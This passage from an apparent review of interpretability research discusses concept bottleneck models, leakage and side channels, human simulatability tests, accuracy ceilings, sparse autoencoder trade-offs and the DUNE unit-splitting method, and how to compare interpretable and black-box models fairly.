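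The evidence supports the explanations less well. Measuring the overlap in the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of the other units. If five concepts each have a weight of 1 and 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.02, the unnamed units can contribute 10 to the score and the concepts only 5. Given their accuracies, the two models must also give different answers for at least 25.7% of the photographs. The unnamed units probably account for most of this difference, and a formula over the 22 concepts can't include them. The leaky model therefore does well on the third question and reasonably well on the fourth, but a formula for it is likely to fail the first.

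Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse the model's prediction with the correct answer. If a model uses only true-or-false values for its 22 concepts, a formula over them can describe every prediction it makes, including those that are wrong because the list is incomplete. Leakage, however, limits how much of the model a formula can describe. Accepting it may be reasonable for someone who mainly needs accurate predictions that an expert can correct, but not for someone who needs to check the whole rule.

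The defence also leaves the question of safety open. Espinosa Zarlenga considers worries about shortcuts legitimate and sees them as a general problem of neural networks. But they matter more for logical explanations, because one purpose of a formula is to reveal shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow. The formula won't reveal this shortcut if an unnamed unit detects the snow.

### Can people predict the network?

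An explanation can pass all four tests and still not help people predict the model's outputs. Researchers call a model *simulatable* if people can make these predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) notes that researchers often test faithfulness by training another black-box model to predict the outputs from the explanations. The second model might easily use a formula with 1,000 conditions, which no person could apply.

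*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and predict how it will change when the input changes. The second test resembles an intervention, except that a person makes the prediction instead of the formula. The study first measured how well people predicted without explanations, to isolate the effect of the explanations. Explanations that combined several methods received some of the highest quality ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions, so high ratings can't replace these tests.

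*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports more discouraging results. While practicing, participants could edit texts and see how the model's prediction and explanation changed. Afterwards, they predicted its outputs for new texts only slightly better than by guessing, and the explanations made no measurable difference. This was true even for a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, a type researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

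Short formulas may help people predict the network better than word weights do, because a person can apply bed ∧ ¬stove exactly but can't add up dozens of weights in their head. This only works if each concept's name matches what its unit detects. People would look at a photograph to decide whether it shows a stove, whereas the network would use its stove unit. If that unit actually detects tiles, people who apply the rule perfectly will still mispredict the network for a tiled bedroom. A study could check whether the names or the formula cause the errors by giving one group the photographs and another the network's true-or-false concept values. If only the first group does badly, the names are misleading. If both do, the formula itself is wrong or too hard to use.

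## What interpretability costs in accuracy

A readable model can be less accurate than a black box for several unrelated reasons. The concept list may omit something that determines the label, or the label predictor may be too simple to combine the concepts correctly. Rounding concepts to true or false discards information, and a layer with one concept per unit may have too little capacity. The concept encoder can also make mistakes. Each fault has a different remedy, so a single figure for the accuracy lost doesn't show what to fix.

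### Where the loss occurs

Missing concepts set a ceiling that no label predictor can break. Suppose 100 photographs all show a bed and a lamp but no stove, and 60 of them are bedrooms and 40 are hospital wards. A rule over these three concepts gives all 100 the same answer, so it is right for 60 at most. Random guessing doesn't help: a model that answers "bedroom" for a random 60% of them is right for 52 on average. If the dataset also contains 100 kitchens that the rule always gets right, the ceiling for the whole set is 80%. In general,

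highest possible accuracy = Σ_c max_y P(c, y),

where P(c, y) is the share of photographs with concept values c and label y. For each combination of concept values, the best rule picks the most common label.

A bottleneck model that beats this ceiling must be using more than true-or-false values, for instance through leakage. The ceiling is hard to measure with many concepts, because nearly every photograph in a small dataset may have its own combination of concepts, and the formula then gives a misleading value close to 100%.

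Even a complete list of concepts isn't enough if the predictor can't combine them. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right. The effect varies on real data. In the LogicCBM experiments, a multilayer predictor did much better than a linear one on everyday objects but slightly worse on birds.

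Rounding concept values can reduce accuracy even when every value is sensible. Suppose a label requires ten concepts to be true, and the encoder gives each a value of 0.9. A formula rounds all ten to "true" and outputs "yes". If the values are accurate probabilities and the concepts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so "no" would be the better answer.

Limiting each unit to one concept can reduce accuracy when a task needs more concepts than the layer has units. In the earlier example of superposition, two units stored three concepts with an error in one of the eight combinations. Limited to one concept each, they could store only two concepts. Adding units to the layer avoids this loss of accuracy but makes the network larger.

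### From the first bottleneck models to side channels

Results from 2020 already showed that the effect of interpretability on accuracy varies. The jointly trained bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues classified 80.1% of the bird photographs correctly and the independently trained one 76.0%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee x-rays, all three kinds of bottleneck model had slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network.

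The bird dataset had a long list of concepts, and every photograph of a species received the same concept labels, so missing concepts probably explain little of that accuracy gap. They matter far more when the list is short, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment with 22 of the 112 concepts.

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, let more information through. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

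embedding = p × present + (1 − p) × absent.

If p = 0.9 for "bed", the label predictor receives a mix of 90% of the "present" list and 10% of the "absent" list. Both lists can contain details of the image that "bed" doesn't cover. Setting p to 1 by hand removes the "absent" list, but the "present" list still depends on the image.

Debot and Marra group such designs with others that have a *side channel*, a path that carries information other than the named concepts from the image to the label predictor. The side channel can be an embedding, a few spare units, or the choice of a rule, as in the concept-based memory reasoner. Like the memory reasoner, these models can typically imitate any classifier, whatever concepts are on the list.

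A side channel can also make up for a predictor that is too simple. In the "exactly one of two" example, the concept list is complete, but a linear predictor still needs an extra, unnamed unit to reach full accuracy. If this unit, z, is 1 only when both concepts are true, then c₁ + c₂ − 2z gives the correct label for all four combinations. Debot and Marra conclude that a model with a simple, readable predictor may depend more on its side channel than one with a neural network as predictor. Simplifying the predictor can therefore make its inputs harder to interpret.

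To measure this dependence, Debot and Marra run each model in two modes. The normal mode uses the image's own side-channel values. The bottleneck mode replaces them with values that don't depend on the image, such as the average distribution over the training data. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of images on which the two modes agree. If the modes agree on 600 of 1,000 images, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, but the inequality they cite yields about 56% to 64%. The score can also be misleadingly high for rare classes, because two modes that almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time.

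Training can penalise disagreement between the modes, and the designer chooses the penalty's weight according to how much accuracy they will give up for predictions that rely on the concepts. Debot and Marra report that existing models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels, and that the penalty substantially reduces this dependence.

### Comparisons on the same data

The robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues makes it possible to separate some of these losses, because its authors know the true rule. They trained four kinds of concept model and a black-box network ten times each. The complete list has the seven concepts of the true rule. The incomplete list, as before, names six of the ten foot shapes instead of "pointy feet". The table gives average accuracy in per cent, before and after correcting all the concept values on which a model was uncertain:

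| Model | Complete list | Complete, corrected | Incomplete list | Incomplete, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Concept embedding | 84.2 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic | 86.8 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Energy-based | 87.3 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

For the standard model, the first two columns differ by about 7.5 points, mostly because the encoder detected some concepts wrongly. Much of the difference comes from one concept, whether the robot has knees, on which the encoder did no better than chance. Leaving out the foot concept lowers accuracy after correction by another 6.3 points, from 92.0% to 85.7%. With the right concepts and correct values, the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy here. The model beats the black box, which reached 88%, by four points, but that lead depends on corrections, which the black box can't use.

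Concept embeddings recovered most of the accuracy lost when a concept was missing, but they didn't improve accuracy when the concept list was complete. They also didn't store the missing information in a form that transfers reliably to unfamiliar robots. A classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet identified the foot shape with 99% accuracy. One trained on familiar robots was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run.

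The energy-based model lost accuracy for another reason. It uses one encoding of the image to predict both the concepts and the label, and learning the incomplete list of concepts made this encoding worse. When trained without the concept objectives, the model was 8 points more accurate.

In the earlier test, rounding the concept values didn't reduce the standard model's accuracy when its concept labels were correct, but reduced it a lot when the labels came from CLIP.

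Concepts can help, as in a second task, where models had to decide whether a completed Sudoku board was valid. The task has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of those they labelled themselves. When the images were clearly legible, the standard bottleneck model labelled 79.8% of the boards and the black box only 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the task is easier for the concept model because it learns to check each constraint separately and then to combine the results.

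The same structure makes small errors add up. If each of the 27 concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a valid board has a 24% chance of at least one error. At a 2.5% error rate, the chance is about half. On blurrier images, where accuracy on each concept was only a few percentage points lower, the share of boards that the bottleneck model could label fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

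### A proven trade-off for sparse autoencoders

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study the conflict between keeping a sparse autoencoder's rate, distortion and polysemanticity low. The *rate* is the average number of active features, the *distortion* is the mean squared error of the reconstructed activations, and *polysemanticity* measures how far the features are from matching one concept each. A feature's polysemanticity is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between it and its closest concept, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts.

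Consider 100 photographs, of which 40 show a bed and a lamp, 10 only a bed, 10 only a lamp and 40 neither. Each concept adds its own perpendicular direction of length 1 to the activations, so leaving out a concept, or wrongly adding one, costs a squared error of 1:

| Features | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for beds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One that detects beds and writes "bed and lamp" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
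| One for beds and one for lamps | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed feature is wrong only for the 20 photographs that show one object without the other. At the same rate, its error is less than half that of the pure bed feature. Pure features need twice the rate to match its error.

By the paper's most general theorem, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate for a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion for a given rate. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter limit just leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. For the same reason, it doesn't prove that a stricter limit ever raises the rate or distortion. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter limit can leave both unchanged for some data, although they also write that tightening it is "never a free lunch".

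A second theorem shows that if the best autoencoder at a given rate mixes concepts, any pure autoencoder with the same or lower distortion has a higher rate. The theorem assumes that the concept directions are perpendicular and that every feature reads and writes whole concepts. Under these assumptions, the rate and distortion of a pure autoencoder add up to the average number of concepts present. In the example this average is 1.0, which matches the sum in both pure rows of the table.

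Mixing is favoured when concepts often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, if a bed and a lamp each appear independently in 80% of photographs, 64 photographs in 100 show both and 16 show only a bed, so the bed feature still gains by also writing "lamp". In experiments with 20 artificial concepts in a six-dimensional space, purer features led to higher rates or larger errors, as predicted.

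The theorems don't directly establish how accurate a trained classifier can be, because they concern an autoencoder that describes a layer, and they measure error by the difference in activations rather than the number of wrong labels. A classifier only has to preserve the information that affects the label, not every concept in its activations. It also has no limit on the number of active units unless a designer adds one.

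A smaller reconstruction error does not always mean a smaller loss of accuracy. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations in two image classifiers with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.9% in one classifier, where the autoencoder missed about 20% of the variance, and from 84.3% to 82.2% in the other, where the autoencoder missed only 11%.

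### Splitting units without changing the network

DUNE, the method that Bağcı and colleagues propose, avoids these losses by dividing each polysemantic unit into several subunits whose activations add up to the original. It works on one trained layer and needs no concept labels:

1. For each unit, it collects the image regions that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each region, it multiplies every input to the unit by its weight, which shows how much each input contributed.
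3. It groups regions with similar contributions. Each group should correspond to one concept.
4. It gives each group a subunit and divides the unit's incoming weights among the subunits. An input that clearly matters to one group goes to that subunit, and the subunits share the others equally.

Suppose a unit responds to both dogs and violins because it has a weight of 2 for fur, 3 for wood and 1 for edges. DUNE might split it like this:

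| | Fur | Wood | Edges | Dog (fur and edges) | Violin (wood and edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In both columns on the right, the subunits add up to the original activation. The network adds them before applying the non-linear function, so its outputs stay the same for every possible input.

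The main test split the units in the last of the 12 layers of DINOv2, an image model, into about eight times as many subunits. Accuracy was 84.29%, compared with 84.3% for the unchanged model. The coherence score for the images that most strongly activate each unit rose from 36.2 to 64.9, while the best sparse autoencoder scored 56.9. Splitting the weights at random gave a score of 35.7, so the additional units alone don't explain the gain.

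The subunits still fall far short of representing one concept each. When Bağcı and colleagues predicted each subunit's activation from its best-matching concept, the average correlation with the actual activation was only 0.34, up from 0.10 for the original units. They also applied the method to single layers of other image models and of two small language models, where accuracy or predictions stayed the same by construction. In the main language-model test, however, some autoencoders scored better than the method did on several standard measures of interpretability.

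Processing a batch of images took 17% longer than with the original model, and splitting the layer took more than a day on one graphics processor. Several subunits may also represent the same concept, because the method treats each original unit separately.

The more important limitation is that the next layer still receives only the sum. If a dog and a violin produce the same total, later layers can't distinguish which subunit it came from. DUNE therefore improves the description of a layer, but the network still doesn't compute with separate concepts, and DUNE doesn't satisfy the disentanglement constraint.

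### Is a loss inevitable?

Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They reason that many models often fit the same data about equally well, and that at least one of them is probably readable. People can also find and correct mistakes in a readable model or its data, which may make the final version more accurate. Concept whitening gives their view limited support, because it changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points but left most axes without names.

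Debot and Marra think an accuracy gap is inevitable for pure bottleneck models, because listing every concept a task needs is often infeasible. Gao and colleagues likewise don't expect their weight-sparse language models to match the best dense ones.

People disagree partly because they compare different things. The best model with a constraint can't be better than the best model without it, for the same reason that the general autoencoder theorem holds. But the two can be equally good, and training rarely finds the best model of either kind. With limited data, a constraint that suits the task can lead training to a better solution, as the Sudoku results suggest. An accurate model is more likely to exist within the constraint, and training is more likely to find it, for a hospital table with 90 columns than for general text, where nobody can list the concepts.

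Studies of monosemantic units, which respond to one concept each, also leave open whether interpretability reduces accuracy. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites two apparently conflicting findings, that less specialised units improved performance and that specialised units go with greater capacity. Both may be true, since more capable models could have more specialised units because of their extra capacity, even if forcing a given model to have more specialised units makes it worse.

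The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental" polysemanticity, in which a network mixes concepts even though it has enough units to keep them apart. This mixing doesn't increase capacity, so removing it could in principle leave accuracy unchanged. The survey notes that when units are scarce, a network without superposition learns only the most important features. Its accuracy then depends on how much the features it leaves out matter.

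### What makes a comparison fair

A concept model and a black box should be trained on the same labels when their accuracy is compared. In the Sudoku test, the concept models received 27 concept labels for each board, whereas the black box learned only whether the board was valid. A stronger baseline would be a network that also learns to predict the 27 constraints but can use anything in the image for its final answer. If this network classified as many boards correctly as the bottleneck model, the extra labels would explain the result rather than the bottleneck.

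A weight-sparse language model may look efficient because it has few nonzero weights, but still need far more computation than a dense model of similar ability. Comparing models with and without a constraint at several levels of computation, as Guide Labs did, gives a better estimate of how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

A fair comparison also requires tuning all the methods equally carefully on the measure used to compare them. Bağcı and colleagues tried 9 or 27 settings for each kind of autoencoder, but chose among them by reconstruction error and sparsity rather than by the coherence scores used to compare the methods. Better tuning of the competing methods might have narrowed the gap in coherence. Similarly, comparing a readable model with a poorly tuned black box would hide the accuracy lost by choosing the readable one.

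Repeated training runs and varied data also matter. The standard error for the Sudoku models was sometimes above 10 points even with ten runs, so the order of the concept models is uncertain, although their lead over the black box is clear. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept models since 2020 used the same dataset of bird photographs, which has noisy and missing concept labels.

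Finally, models should be compared under the conditions in which they will be used. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight for knees to be zero or higher, although knees count against the label. The constrained model did not use knees, and it was more accurate than the unconstrained one before any concepts were corrected because the encoder couldn't detect knees anyway. Correcting every concept improved the constrained model by only 1 to 2 points and the unconstrained one by about 8, which made the unconstrained model more accurate.
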